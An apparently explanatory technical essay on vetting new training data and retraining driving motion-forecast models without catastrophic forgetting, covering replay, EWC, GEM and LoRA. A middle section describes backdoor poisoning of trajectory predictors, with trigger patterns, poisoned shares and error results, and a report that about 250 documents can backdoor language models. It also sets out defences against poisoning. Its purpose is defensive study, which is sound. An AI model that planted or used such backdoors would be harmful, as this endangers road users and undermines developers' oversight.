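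$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=k\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p=0.02$ and $k=50$, $p'$ is 0.505. The model would predict a cut-in at about half of all merges, and the car would brake for drivers who were not going to move over.

The error comes from choosing scenes by how they ended. If developers choose scenes by what was visible beforehand, such as a tow truck ahead, and include every such scene whether or not anything went wrong, the outcomes keep their natural proportions. They can then collect any number of tow-truck scenes without training the model to predict that such scenes usually end in collisions. Xu and colleagues' categories include cyclists who lose control and drivers who cut across aggressively. These make a demanding test, but a forecaster trained on them alone would predict both behaviors too often.

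Place and season can skew a batch too. Most scenes in the Waymo dataset come from three cities, and the other cities appear only in the test data. This split suits a benchmark, which should measure how well a model transfers, but in a training batch it would let the model associate a new behaviour with the roads where developers happened to record it. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a dataset that is incomplete because it has no night-time scenes, although the car is meant to drive at night.

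Developers also skew training data towards new examples on purpose, because a small batch would otherwise be a negligible share of the total. Two thousand new examples added to the 541 million in the Waymo forecasting study would make up 0.0004 per cent of the data. To raise that share to 1 per cent, the training software would have to show each new example about 2,700 times for every pass through the old data, and the model might memorise them. Brower-Sinning objects that automated retraining pipelines have no informed way of combining new data with old. She proposes that developers analyse how the two differ and audit where the deployed model failed, and with what consequences, before they select data.

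### Labels that repeat the model's own errors

It is tempting to let the model label new data itself, since this costs almost nothing. Suppose it gives each possible path $m$ a probability $\pi_m$, and developers train the next version, with probabilities $\pi'_m$, to match. The penalty is

$$-\sum_m \pi_m \log \pi'_m$$

which is smallest when $\pi'_m=\pi_m$ for every path. The new version has no reason to differ from the old one, so it learns nothing. If developers instead treat the most likely path as the correct answer, the penalty is smallest when that path has a probability of 1. A forecast of 0.7 then climbs towards certainty although nobody has observed what happened. If the forecast was wrong, the update has turned a doubtful error into a confident one, which most novelty detectors miss.

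Recorded outcomes protect a motion forecaster from the crudest form of this. The towed pickup went where it went, whatever the model expected. But predictions can still slip into the record when a road user is out of sight. In the 2023 San Francisco crash, Cruise's software kept predicting that the hidden front section of a bus was moving forward. Had a labelling tool filled the gap in the track with that prediction, the next model would have learned that the bus did drive on. (Cruise has not reported that this happened.)

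Models with a common origin can also share errors. Waymo adapts its Driver, the simulator that tests it and the Critic that evaluates it from one foundation model. The Critic flags poor driving in the logs and verifies the fixes after retraining. If the shared model doesn't distinguish a towed pickup from any other pickup, the Driver may mishandle it, the simulator may move it unrealistically and the Critic may not flag the poor driving. Waymo presents the common foundation as a strength because improving it benefits all three. The company also has outside evidence from collisions and rider feedback, but it has not published how often the three make the same mistake.

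Even human ratings can be limited by the model that generates the options. For *WOD-E2E*, an existing forecasting model generated up to 64 possible paths for the car in each scene. Software cut these to a small set, usually fewer than 12, from which raters chose three to score out of ten. The raters could reject a bad path, but they could not choose a better one that the model had not generated.

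### Bad driving, and driving around a robotaxi

Some accurate records are still bad training data. People speed, roll through stop signs and follow too closely, and a model trained to copy them will do the same. NVIDIA's annotators therefore discard clips of illegal or unsafe driving.

Whether a record of bad driving is harmful depends on whose driving it shows. A model that plans the car's own path should not learn to jump red lights, but a model that forecasts other cars has to learn that some drivers do. Deleting those records would make it dangerously underestimate that risk. One network now often does both jobs, so developers may need to keep a scene for the behaviour of the surrounding traffic and exclude only the recorded car's path from the driving the network learns to imitate.

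Other people also behave differently around a driverless car. Xu and colleagues searched for pedestrians who made unsafe manoeuvres specific to the autonomous vehicle, which suggests that Waymo sees this behaviour often enough to want a category for it. Waymo's driverless mileage now far exceeds its manually driven mileage, so most of its new records show traffic reacting to a Waymo. The company considers these records irreplaceable because no test driver provokes the same reactions. A robotaxi's model does need data on how people respond to robotaxis, but these are responses to the software that was driving at the time, and an update can change how the car drives.

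Repeated updates could turn this into a feedback loop. For example, a robotaxi might give way at a merge whenever it predicts a cut-in with a probability above 0.3. If local drivers noticed this and pushed in more often, the cut-in rate might rise from 20 to 40 per cent. The retrained model would correctly forecast 40 per cent, the car would give way every time, and still more drivers would push in. The car would get steadily worse at merging, even though every label was true and every forecast was accurate when developers tested it. I know of no published measurement of such a loop in a robotaxi fleet.

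### Deliberate poisoning

Someone who can alter the training data may be able to plant a hidden fault. The poisoned model forecasts normally until its input contains a pattern the attacker chose, such as a certain manoeuvre by a nearby car, and then makes a badly wrong forecast. Ordinary tests won't reveal the fault because their data won't contain the pattern.

In *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023), Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli tested this attack on four forecasting models trained on the public Argoverse dataset. They altered 5 per cent of the training examples, the smallest share they tried. They counted the attack as successful in a case if it added more than a metre to the average forecast error.

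| Model | Error of the clean model (m) | Poisoned model, ordinary cases (m) | Poisoned model, triggered cases (m) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.67 | 91% |
| TNT | 0.95 | 1.14 | 3.61 | 91% |
| LaneGCN | 0.71 | 1.12 | 2.92 | 89% |
| MMTransformer | 0.70 | 1.49 | 3.05 | 80% |

The researchers put a typical urban lane at 3.7 metres wide and a car at 1.7, which leaves a centred car one metre on each side. They also tried a defence that limits the influence of unusual examples during training, but it lowered the attack's success rate by only 3 to 5 percentage points in the two models they tested.

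The researchers call the attack unnoticeable because the error rose by less than half a metre in 82 to 95 per cent of ordinary cases. The averages in the table suggest it would be easier to notice than that. For MMTransformer, the average error on ordinary cases more than doubled, and a developer who had a clean model for comparison would surely have investigated. For HiVT it rose by 14 per cent, which a developer might put down to the new data being harder to predict.

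Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, found a similar effect in one model trained on nuScenes. Altering 5 per cent of the data raised the average error on triggered cases from 3.5 metres to 6.7 metres in one version of the attack and to 4.6 metres in another. The error on ordinary cases rose by less than a metre. The attack worked less well where ordinary traffic in the dataset contradicted the false association. This gives some protection in common situations, but less in a new context, where there are few ordinary examples.

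Five per cent is a lot of data, about 1,600 examples in nuScenes and 10,000 in Argoverse, and it would be 27 million in the Waymo forecasting dataset. An attacker who could reach only a new batch making up a tenth of the training mix would have to poison half of that batch to reach 5 per cent overall. But neither group tested a smaller share, so their results don't show that one would be harmless.

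In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in language models of every size they tested. If the number of bad examples matters more than their share of the data, a larger dataset offers little protection.

This may not carry over to driving. A written trigger can be the same string of characters every time, but no two cars brake in exactly the same way, so a forecaster would have to learn a looser pattern, which might take more examples. Anyone can publish text that a language model's developers may later collect, but a fleet's logs come from the company's own vehicles, so an outsider would have to get at them through a supplier, a labelling contractor or a public dataset. Finding out would require holding the number of poisoned examples fixed while enlarging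 the model and its data, which none of the driving studies above did.

A false correlation that arises by accident can have the same effect as one planted by an attacker. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues also present their method as a way to find the worst false correlations a model could pick up from its data. If every towed pickup in a batch happens to turn right at the next junction, the batch contains such a correlation.

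### Checks before the data join the training set

No single check catches all of these harms, because some can't be detected in the data. For example, a forged track or a skewed sample can consist entirely of plausible scenes.

| Harm | Main check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | People relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels | Rare errors outside the sample, and scenes that people misread too |
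| Skewed sample | Developers count scenes by city, season, hour and outcome, and compare them with the ODD and the full logs | Differences that nobody thought to record |
| The model's own errors as labels | A second sensor or a separately trained model labels the same scenes | Errors that both sources make |
| Bad driving copied as correct | Annotators screen the recorded car's own path | Habits that are legal but poor |
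| Reactions to the system | Developers record who or what was driving, with the software version, and compare reactions | Reactions to a driving style that no car has used yet |
| Poisoning | Developers trace each file to its source, hold new data in quarantine and inspect unusual groups | Tampering at the source, and genuine recordings of staged behaviour |

Auditors need to check 299 labels to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one example of an error that affects 1 per cent of the training set, and 2,995 if it affects 0.1 per cent. An audit spread evenly over the whole set is therefore likely to miss a fault confined to a small new context, so auditors do better to sample the new batch separately.

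Provenance records list which vehicle made a recording, when and where, which software was driving, and which person or model labelled it. Abbaspour and colleagues include traceability and integrity among the properties they take from ISO/PAS 8800, a safety standard for AI in road vehicles. A digital fingerprint taken at upload can show whether anyone altered the file later. Provenance records also let developers undo mistakes. For example, if they discover that a contractor mislabelled cyclists in March, they can find and remove that work instead of discarding the whole month's data.

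While a batch is in quarantine, developers store it apart from the approved data and don't train the candidate on it. They can still use it in an experiment. They train one model with the batch and one without, and for each operational context $c$ compute the difference in error:

$$\Delta_c=E_c^{\text{with}}-E_c^{\text{without}}$$

Training involves some chance, so engineers have to repeat the experiment. If the error normally has a standard deviation of 0.02 metres between runs, then with five runs of each kind the standard error of the difference is $0.02\sqrt{2/5}$, or about 0.013 metres. An increase of 0.03 metres would then deserve a closer look. The experiment would have flagged the rise of 0.09 metres in HiVT. It also catches many other faults, whatever their cause, because it measures how the data affect the model, not how they look. But ten training runs of a large model are expensive,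 and the experiment detects only harm that shows up in the test data. If the test labels came from the same faulty tool as the batch, the fault could even look like an improvement.

Influence tests estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular forecast. When a forecast is wrong, developers can use these tests to find the examples that contributed to the error. Because the tests need a wrong forecast to start from, they are better at explaining known faults than at finding hidden ones. They can also miss many similar examples that each contribute a little.

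Messaoud and colleagues suggest using clustering to look for groups of suspicious examples. They sorted 9,041 recorded paths into groups of similar shape and calculated how many a person would have to inspect in each. If half the paths in a group are poisoned, the chance that seven random picks all miss them is $0.5^7$, or less than 1 per cent. Fewer than 200 inspections in total gave a 99 per cent chance of encountering a poisoned path, even when only 5 per cent of the data were poisoned. The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises a poisoned path on sight. A simpler check for paths that leave the road worked against one form of the attack, which made such paths more common, but not against another, in which the false paths stayed in lane. The researchers warn that stronger attacks may get past all these defences.

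Small faults can also build up over many updates, even when each one passes its checks. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a teaching text on secure AI systems, describes how some organisations make incremental updates and clear out the accumulated biases by retraining from scratch every month or year. Retraining won't help if the faulty data are still in the training set, so developers need to keep versions of the data as well as of the model.

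Vetting takes time, and developers want to move quickly. Tsui's list of challenges at Waymo also includes shortening the cycle so that the models "always learn from the latest driving data". Quarantining new data for two weeks leaves the fleet driving with the old fault for two more weeks, unless the operator restricts the vehicles in the meantime.

### When the filter removes the lesson

Most automatic filters discard examples that don't fit, such as tracks with impossible motion, scenes far from the rest of the data, or examples on which the current model has a large error. They would discard a corrupted recording, but also a genuine recording of a pickup traveling sideways.

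Suppose a batch of 10,000 examples contains 50 real towed pickups and 100 corrupted tracks, and a filter discards the strangest 2 per cent. The 200 discarded examples may include all 100 corrupted tracks and all 50 pickups. The remaining data would then pass every quality check, but the candidate model would still fail to predict the next towed pickup. Rare scenes made up 0.03 per cent of the miles in Xu and colleagues' logs, so a filter that dropped only the strangest 0.1 per cent could in principle have dropped all of them.

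Filtering data by rules about good driving carries the same risk. Xu and colleagues point out that a car may have to drive partly off the road to avoid an emergency, although common scoring methods penalise this heavily. A filter that rejects every off-road path would delete these recordings, and the model would have no examples of justified swerves.

Developers can reduce the loss by using the filter to sort examples for review instead of deleting them. At two minutes each, a person could review the 200 strangest examples in under seven hours. Reviewers can check whether the lidar and the cameras agree about the motion, and whether other vehicles recorded something similar on other days. A sensor fault usually fails one of these tests, and a real context that recurs should pass both. A context the fleet has recorded only once is harder to judge, because no second recording exists to confirm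 it. Discarding it may lose the only example, so it is sensible to keep it in quarantine until another turns up.

Developers can also measure how many valid scenes a filter removes. They mix verified scenes from the new context into the batch and count how many survive. If 10 of 40 disappear, the filter is removing about a quarter of such scenes, though with so small a sample the true figure could be from 14 to 40 per cent. They can then loosen the filter for that context and accept more manual review, or go back to the logs for more examples.

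## Retraining on the new context without losing the old ones

Suppose developers have 2,000 good recordings of towed vehicles after vetting. The quickest option is to continue training the deployed model on those recordings alone. Its forecasts for towed vehicles should improve, but catastrophic forgetting may make its forecasts for ordinary cars at ordinary junctions much worse.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *H2C*, measured this effect with recordings from real roads. They trained a forecasting model on an American intersection and counted a miss whenever a predicted position was more than a metre off to the side, or more than one to two metres off along the road, depending on speed. The miss rate at the intersection was 21.64 per cent. It rose to 28.51 per cent after they trained the same model on an American roundabout, and to 50.4 per cent after further training on a Chinese roundabout.

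### Why new training overwrites old abilities

A neural network doesn't keep each context in its own place. The parameters that shape a forecast at a roundabout also shape forecasts at intersections. Training changes them by gradient descent, which repeats one small step many times:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss (the average penalty on the training examples) and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The derivative points in the direction that increases the loss, so the step goes the opposite way. If every example shows a tow truck, $\mathcal{L}$ measures only the error in tow truck forecasts. Training therefore takes a step that slightly improves those forecasts even if it makes the forecasts for roundabouts much worse.

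Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) also explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that forgetting occurs because parameters that matter for the first task change to suit the second. A lower learning rate reduces forgetting but also limits what the model learns. Ghobrial and colleagues tried to find a rate that avoided both problems but still saw significant forgetting.

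The order of the training examples is enough to make a network forget what it learned earlier. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, used 20 sets of handwritten digits, each rotated by a different angle. A network trained on all the sets shuffled together classified 83 per cent of test digits correctly, while the same kind of network trained on one angle after another classified 53 per cent correctly. Longer training on each new set increased the forgetting. With five passes through each set instead of one, the accuracy of the network trained in sequence fell to 43 per cent, while that of the shuffled network rose to 89 per cent.

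### Retraining from scratch or fine-tuning

Developers can avoid the problem by adding the new recordings to all the old ones, shuffling them and training a new model from scratch. Ghobrial and colleagues say this gives the best guarantee against losing earlier abilities. At the other extreme, developers can fine-tune the deployed model by training it further on only the new recordings.

| | Full retraining | Fine-tuning on new data only |
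|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | Grows with all the data collected so far | Grows with the new batch |
| Storage | All the old training data | The deployed model and the new batch |
| Speed | Slow, so the fleet keeps the old fault for longer | Fast |
| Main risk | The new context is too small a share of the data to have much effect | Catastrophic forgetting |

The gap in training time between full retraining and fine-tuning widens with every update. In *Class-Incremental Motion Forecasting*, Schischka, Gosala and colleagues (2026) split a public driving dataset into three nearly equal parts and added them one at a time. Full retraining took 3 hours 17 minutes for the first part, 6 hours 41 minutes for the first two and 9 hours 59 minutes for all three, almost 20 hours in total. Their incremental method took 12 and a half hours, including the time to label data automatically. If training time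 is proportional to the amount of data, and training on one batch takes one unit of time, ten equal batches require $1+2+\dots+10=55$ units of full retraining but only 10 units of fine-tuning.

Full retraining may also require new labels for old data. If developers want the model to recognise e-scooters, for example, they have to label the e-scooters that annotators ignored in the old recordings. Schischka and colleagues call this economically prohibitive. The problem is smaller for a motion forecaster that already treats towed pickups as vehicles, because the recorded paths of other vehicles are still correct.

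Even after full retraining, a model may fail on old cases that the previous version handled correctly, because training from a different random start can produce different mistakes even on the same data. But full retraining uses data from the old contexts throughout, while fine-tuning on new data alone uses none.

### Replay

Replay is a compromise. Developers start from the deployed model and mix stored examples from earlier contexts into the new training data. The loss becomes

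$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{stored}}(\theta)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the stored examples count. A step that would ruin the forecasts at roundabouts now raises the second term, provided that the store contains suitable roundabouts.

The simplest way to fill the store is at random. With reservoir sampling, developers keep the first $M$ examples, where $M$ is the size of the store. After that, the $n$th example enters with probability $M/n$ and replaces a randomly chosen stored example. Every example has the same chance of being in the store at the end, and developers don't need to know in advance how many examples there will be.

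Giving every example an equal chance of being stored favours large contexts, however. Lin and colleagues used 252,704 training examples from eight locations, and the smallest location supplied only 3,400. A random store of 2,000 would contain about 27 examples from that location. They therefore filled half of the store at random and chose the other half for diversity, which they measured by comparing the examples' gradients. If two examples would push the parameters in nearly the same direction, the model learns little from the second that it doesn't learn from the first, so their method is more likely to replace the second.

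H2C, as they call the method, keeps three things for each stored example: the input $x$, the true position $y$ and the model's output $\hat y$ when it first trained on that example. During later training, the penalty on a stored example is

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\big\|f_\theta(x)-\hat y\big\|^2$$

The first term keeps the forecast close to what happened, and the second keeps it close to what the model used to predict.

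The researchers tested H2C on INTERACTION, a public set of vehicle paths filmed by drones at intersections, roundabouts and motorway merges in the United States, China and Germany. They trained one forecasting model on the locations in sequence, in groups of five, six, seven and eight. The model saw each new example once, and the store held 2,000 examples. To measure forgetting, they took the miss rate at each earlier location after the last round of training, subtracted the miss rate just after the model had learned that location, and averaged the differences. The results for all eight locations were:

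| Method | Use of old data | Average miss rate | Forgetting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | None | 32.54% | 30.81 |
| DER | Imitates its earlier outputs on randomly stored examples | 17.09% | 14.18 |
| GSS | Mixes diverse stored examples into training | 10.44% | 7.97 |
| A-GEM | Blocks steps that would harm stored examples on average | 8.75% | 4.08 |
| H2C | Replays random and diverse examples | 5.10% | 3.02 |
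| Joint | Trains on all locations together | 4.14% | Not applicable |

The paper's main result is that H2C reduced forgetting by 22.71 per cent on average, but this figure is in percentage points. Across the four groups, average forgetting fell from 24.6 points with Vanilla to 1.9 with H2C, a relative reduction of about 92 per cent. The paper also claims that the error in the final predicted position fell by 5.26 metres on average, but 5.26 is the sum of the reductions in the four groups, and the average is about 1.3 metres.

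Vanilla is a weak baseline because it has no means of retaining what it learned earlier. A-GEM is a more useful comparison. Its average forgetting was 4.0 points, about twice that of H2C. H2C also had a lower average miss rate than joint training in three of the four groups. But the researchers limited joint training to one pass through the data to match the other methods, and a developer retraining from scratch would normally make several, so the result doesn't show that a small store is as good as full retraining.

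It is also hard to tell which part of H2C helps most. The researchers suggest that DER did worse partly because storing examples at random left too few from some locations. But DER, as they describe it, only imitates old outputs, while H2C also trains on the true positions. A model's first output for an example may be poor, and copying it would preserve the error. An experiment that changed only how examples are chosen would show how much that choice matters.

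The size of the store is unclear because the paper measures it inconsistently. It mostly counts single examples, which makes 2,000 of them 0.8 per cent of the data. In one place it counts batches of eight examples, which would make the share 6.3 per cent. All the results come from one dataset, one forecasting model and one order of locations. The researchers have not yet tested how the better forecasts affect a car's driving.

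*Complementary Learning System Empowers Online Continual Learning of Vehicle Motion Forecasting* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is not independent confirmation, because it comes largely from the same group and uses the same eight locations in the same order. Its method, Dual-LS, adds a fast-changing and a slow-changing copy of the model to the two kinds of stored example. The paper reports up to 74.31 per cent less forgetting, and 94.02 per cent less memory than joint training. In one test case, a car was circling a roundabout and would stay on it. After training on further locations, a model without protection against forgetting predicted that the car would leave at the next exit, while Dual-LS still placed it close to its true position.

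### New kinds of road user

H2C and Dual-LS adapt a model to new places without changing its task. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), this is the most common kind of continual learning in motion prediction. Schischka and colleagues studied a harder case, in which each update introduces a new kind of road user and the model must find it in camera images before forecasting its path.

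One study trained a model on nuScenes in seven steps, each with labels for only one class: cars, pedestrians, trucks, trailers, motorcycles, bicycles and buses. The model was scored on detection and forecasting combined, with a maximum of 100. Joint training on all the labels scored 19.9. Training in steps without protection against forgetting scored 1.8 overall and zero for cars. This forgetting is more severe than at INTERACTION's roundabouts. The missing labels help to explain the difference, because the later recordings still contained cars, and training treated these unlabeled cars as background.

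The researchers' remedy, OMEN, first uses the old model to label familiar road users in the new recordings. This alone raised the score to 11.8. The old model then detects each object in later frames, and OMEN treats those positions as the object's true path, which raised the score to 13.7. A separate image model checks whether the labelled objects are visible, and removing false ones raised the score to 14.6. Replaying 30 stored sequences raised it to 15.6.

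The image check was necessary because the model became more confident with each step and also detected more objects that weren't there. Without the check, each new model would have learned from the previous model's false detections.

Choosing which sequences to store helped OMEN less than H2C's results might suggest. OMEN favours scenes with many moving objects, and scored 16.2 on objects moving in a straight line, compared with 15.7 with random selection. Its final score was well below joint training's 19.9, although joint training also had more recordings. On a second dataset, Argoverse 2, which has more sequences and a shorter forecast, OMEN came much closer, scoring 29.4 compared with joint training's 30.8.

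In these experiments, old classes kept appearing in the new recordings. If a class vanished, the old model would have no examples of it to label, and only the stored sequences would protect it from being forgotten. The researchers expect more forgetting in that case. An update for snow could have this problem if cyclists stay at home in winter.

### A penalty on changing important parameters

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, protects old abilities without using old recordings during the update. It assumes that some parameters matter much more than others and makes those harder to change. Its loss is

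$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{*}$ is the value of parameter $i$ in the deployed model, $F_i$ is its importance to the old contexts, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect performance on those contexts. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each parameter back toward its old value, with a stiffer spring for more important parameters.

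To obtain $F_i$, developers run old examples through the deployed model and average the squared derivative of the log-probability with respect to parameter $i$. This average is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. Near an optimum, it approximates the curvature of the old loss, or how sharply the loss rises when the parameter moves. The penalty therefore stands in for the old data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty from Bayes' rule. They use what the old data imply about the parameters as the starting belief for the new training, and approximate that belief with a bell curve centred on the old values.

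A model with one parameter shows the trade-off. Let the old optimum be 0, with importance 4, and the new optimum be 1, with curvature 1. The old loss rises by $\tfrac12\cdot4\,\theta^2=2\theta^2$, and the new loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. EWC minimises

$$\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\cdot4\,\theta^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\theta-1+4\lambda\theta=0$, so

$$\theta=\frac{1}{1+4\lambda}$$

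| $\lambda$ | $\theta$ | Rise in old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.476 |

At $\lambda=0$, the model learns the new context perfectly, but the old loss rises by 2. At $\lambda=1$, the old loss rises by only 0.08, but the new loss falls only from 0.5 to 0.32, about a third of the possible reduction. No value of $\lambda$ makes both losses zero, because the two contexts need different values of the model's only parameter.

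Real networks have millions of parameters, and EWC relies on some of them being able to change without much harm to performance on the old contexts. For example, if two parameters with importances of 4 and 0.1 both start at 0, and the new context only requires them to add up to 1, the loss on the new context is $\tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_2-1)^2$.

| Training | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | Rise in old loss | New loss |
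|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Same penalty on both (2.05) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| EWC, $\lambda=1$ | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

EWC makes nearly all of the change in the unimportant parameter, and both losses stay small. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern with handwritten digits whose pixels they had shuffled differently for each task. An equal penalty on every parameter reduced forgetting but left the network unable to learn the second task properly, while EWC let it learn both. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found much less forgetting too, but slightly slower learning of new tasks.

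Other results are weaker. On Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's rotated digits, EWC reached 55 per cent accuracy after one pass through each set, barely better than the unprotected network's 53 per cent. After five passes, EWC reached 61 per cent and the unprotected network 43 per cent. The penalties also accumulate with each task, and Lin and colleagues warn that a network may eventually have little freedom left to learn.

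EWC can also fail to protect rare contexts. $F_i$ is an average over the old data, so a parameter that matters only in rare scenes can look unimportant. If its importance is 100 in scenes with emergency vehicles and zero elsewhere, and those scenes make up 0.1 per cent of the data, $F_i$ is 0.1, and EWC would let the parameter move almost freely. Developers can calculate importance separately for each context and give the rare ones more weight, but they have to know which contexts to protect. Keeping only the diagonal of the matrix also ignores interactions between parameters, so EWC can miss changes that do little harm separately but a lot together.

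### Steps that must not harm stored examples

Gradient projection uses stored examples to veto harmful steps. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, gradient episodic memory (GEM), minimises the new loss under the condition that, for every earlier context $k$,

$$\mathcal{L}_k(\theta)\le\mathcal{L}_k(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the loss on the stored examples from that context and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ are the parameters before the update. The old loss may fall but must not rise.

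Computing every loss before and after each possible step would be slow, so GEM compares gradients. Let $g$ be the gradient on the new data and $g_k$ the gradient on the stored examples. If $g\cdot g_k\ge0$, the angle between them is at most 90 degrees, and a small step that improves the new forecasts shouldn't harm the old ones. If the product is negative, GEM replaces $g$ with the closest gradient that passes the test. With one earlier context, this is

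$$\tilde g=g-\frac{g\cdot g_k}{g_k\cdot g_k}\,g_k$$

For example, let $g=(1,3)$ and $g_k=(1,-1)$. Their dot product is $-2$, so an ordinary step would raise the old loss by about $2\eta$. The corrected gradient is $(2,2)$, whose dot product with $g_k$ is zero, so the old loss stays about the same. The new loss falls by about $8\eta$ instead of $10\eta$, which is a fifth less.

With only one parameter, GEM can't redirect a step that would raise the old loss, so it blocks the step. In the earlier example, the old gradient is zero at $\theta=0$, so GEM allows the first small step towards 1. After that, any step that reduces the new loss raises the old one, and GEM blocks it. EWC would allow some loss of performance on the old context in order to learn the new one.

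On the rotated digits, GEM reached 86 per cent accuracy, compared with 55 per cent for EWC. But GEM's accuracy depends on the examples it stores. In a test with images of 100 kinds of object, it rose from 49 per cent with 200 stored examples to 65 per cent with 5,120. The gradient test is reliable only for small steps, because it treats the loss as a straight line. Small errors can add up over thousands of steps, so developers still need to measure the loss on the old contexts after training.

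A-GEM, the version in Lin and colleagues' comparison that needs less computation, checks only the average over all earlier contexts. *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) points out that GEM gives a better worst-case guarantee, because A-GEM can let one context get worse while others improve. This is a serious drawback for a vehicle, since an update that makes forecasts slightly better on motorways and much worse near schools could pass A-GEM's test.

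Researchers disagree about whether stored examples should only be used to block updates that raise the old loss, or should also be used for training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato argue that training directly on a small store would make the network memorise it. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) counters that GEM under-uses its store, since it only prevents the old loss from rising and doesn't try to reduce it. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, H2C did better than A-GEM by training on the stored examples, even though A-GEM received information about when the location changed. These results favour replay in this setting, but Lin and colleagues also designed H2C. *ContinualDrive* (2026) proposes a broader benchmark for updates to learned driving planners.

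### Small modules on a frozen model

Developers can also leave the deployed model's parameters unchanged and train a small addition. An adapter is a small layer inserted between existing layers. A low-rank update, usually known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing matrix of parameters $W$:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million parameters. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Together, $B$ and $A$ contain 16,000 parameters, or 1.6 per cent of the number in $W$. Developers train these and leave $W$ unchanged.

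Engineers can restore the deployed model exactly by removing the added term $BA$, so an update is easy to undo. But while the term is active, it changes the model's output in every context, so the vehicle's forecasts at roundabouts can still become less accurate. To prevent this, the vehicle would have to activate the term only in the new context, which comes close to keeping a separate model for each context.

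Studies disagree on how well low-rank updates prevent forgetting. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found less forgetting with standard LoRA and links this to the frozen parameters. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) cites earlier evidence that LoRA preserves more old knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning, though not always, and learns the new task less well. It proposes adding a penalty like that of EWC. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) reports substantial forgetting when LoRA learns from varied data or several tasks in turn. It also found that the updates often used far fewer independent directions than their rank allowed. These experiments involved text and mathematical reasoning, so they are weak evidence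 of how much a motion forecaster would forget.

Schischka and colleagues provide some evidence from driving, though they froze part of a model and did not use LoRA. They trained the motion-forecasting part on cars, then froze it while the rest of the network learned other road users. The frozen part transferred usefully to similar classes, but the score for pedestrians was 10.8, compared with 15.8 when the whole model could adapt. Forecasts for cars were also worse than with OMEN, because the detection layers that supplied the frozen part's input features had changed since it was trained. Developers who freeze one component therefore need to keep its inputs stable.

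### When the order of contexts matters

The order in which developers collect data on new contexts, such as trams and snow, makes little difference if they shuffle all the data together for training. It can make a large difference if they update the model sequentially, especially when the correct forecasts conflict between contexts, when they train for many passes over each batch, or when they include few old examples.

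Lin and colleagues' results hint at this. In their unprotected model, average forgetting was 25.0 percentage points after six locations, 15.7 after seven and 30.8 after eight. The seventh location was an American intersection without traffic lights, like the first, and the eighth was a Chinese motorway merge. Training on the seventh may have restored some of what the model had learned at the first, and training on the merge may have overwritten it. The researchers trained on the locations in only one order, so this explanation is untested.

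A retrained model doesn't always forget the earliest context most. In Schischka and colleagues' experiments, models were more prone to forget the classes that arrived later. Those classes were also the rarest, because the researchers had ordered the classes by number of labels, so we can't separate the effect of arriving late from that of having few examples.

Developers can't freely choose the order in which a fleet encounters new contexts, because they don't control when conditions such as winter arrive. They can wait until they have several new contexts and train on them together, but this delays the fix for each one. Before relying on a method, they can also repeat the training with the contexts in a few different orders. Testing every order is impractical, because eight contexts can be arranged in 40,320 ways.

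### When developers can't keep old recordings

Replay and full retraining both need old examples, but much of the research on continual learning assumes that these are no longer available. Storage is probably not the main obstacle for a large robotaxi company, judging by the size of Waymo's forecasting dataset. It matters more for a small drone or robot that has to store examples on board.

Privacy rules can be a harder limit. Street recordings show faces, number plates and people's movements, and a law or contract may require a company to delete the recordings after a fixed time or when someone asks. A forecaster that works from paths and maps doesn't need the images, so developers can sometimes keep the paths and delete the images. But a path with a time and an address can still identify someone, and developers can't correct old detection errors without the images.

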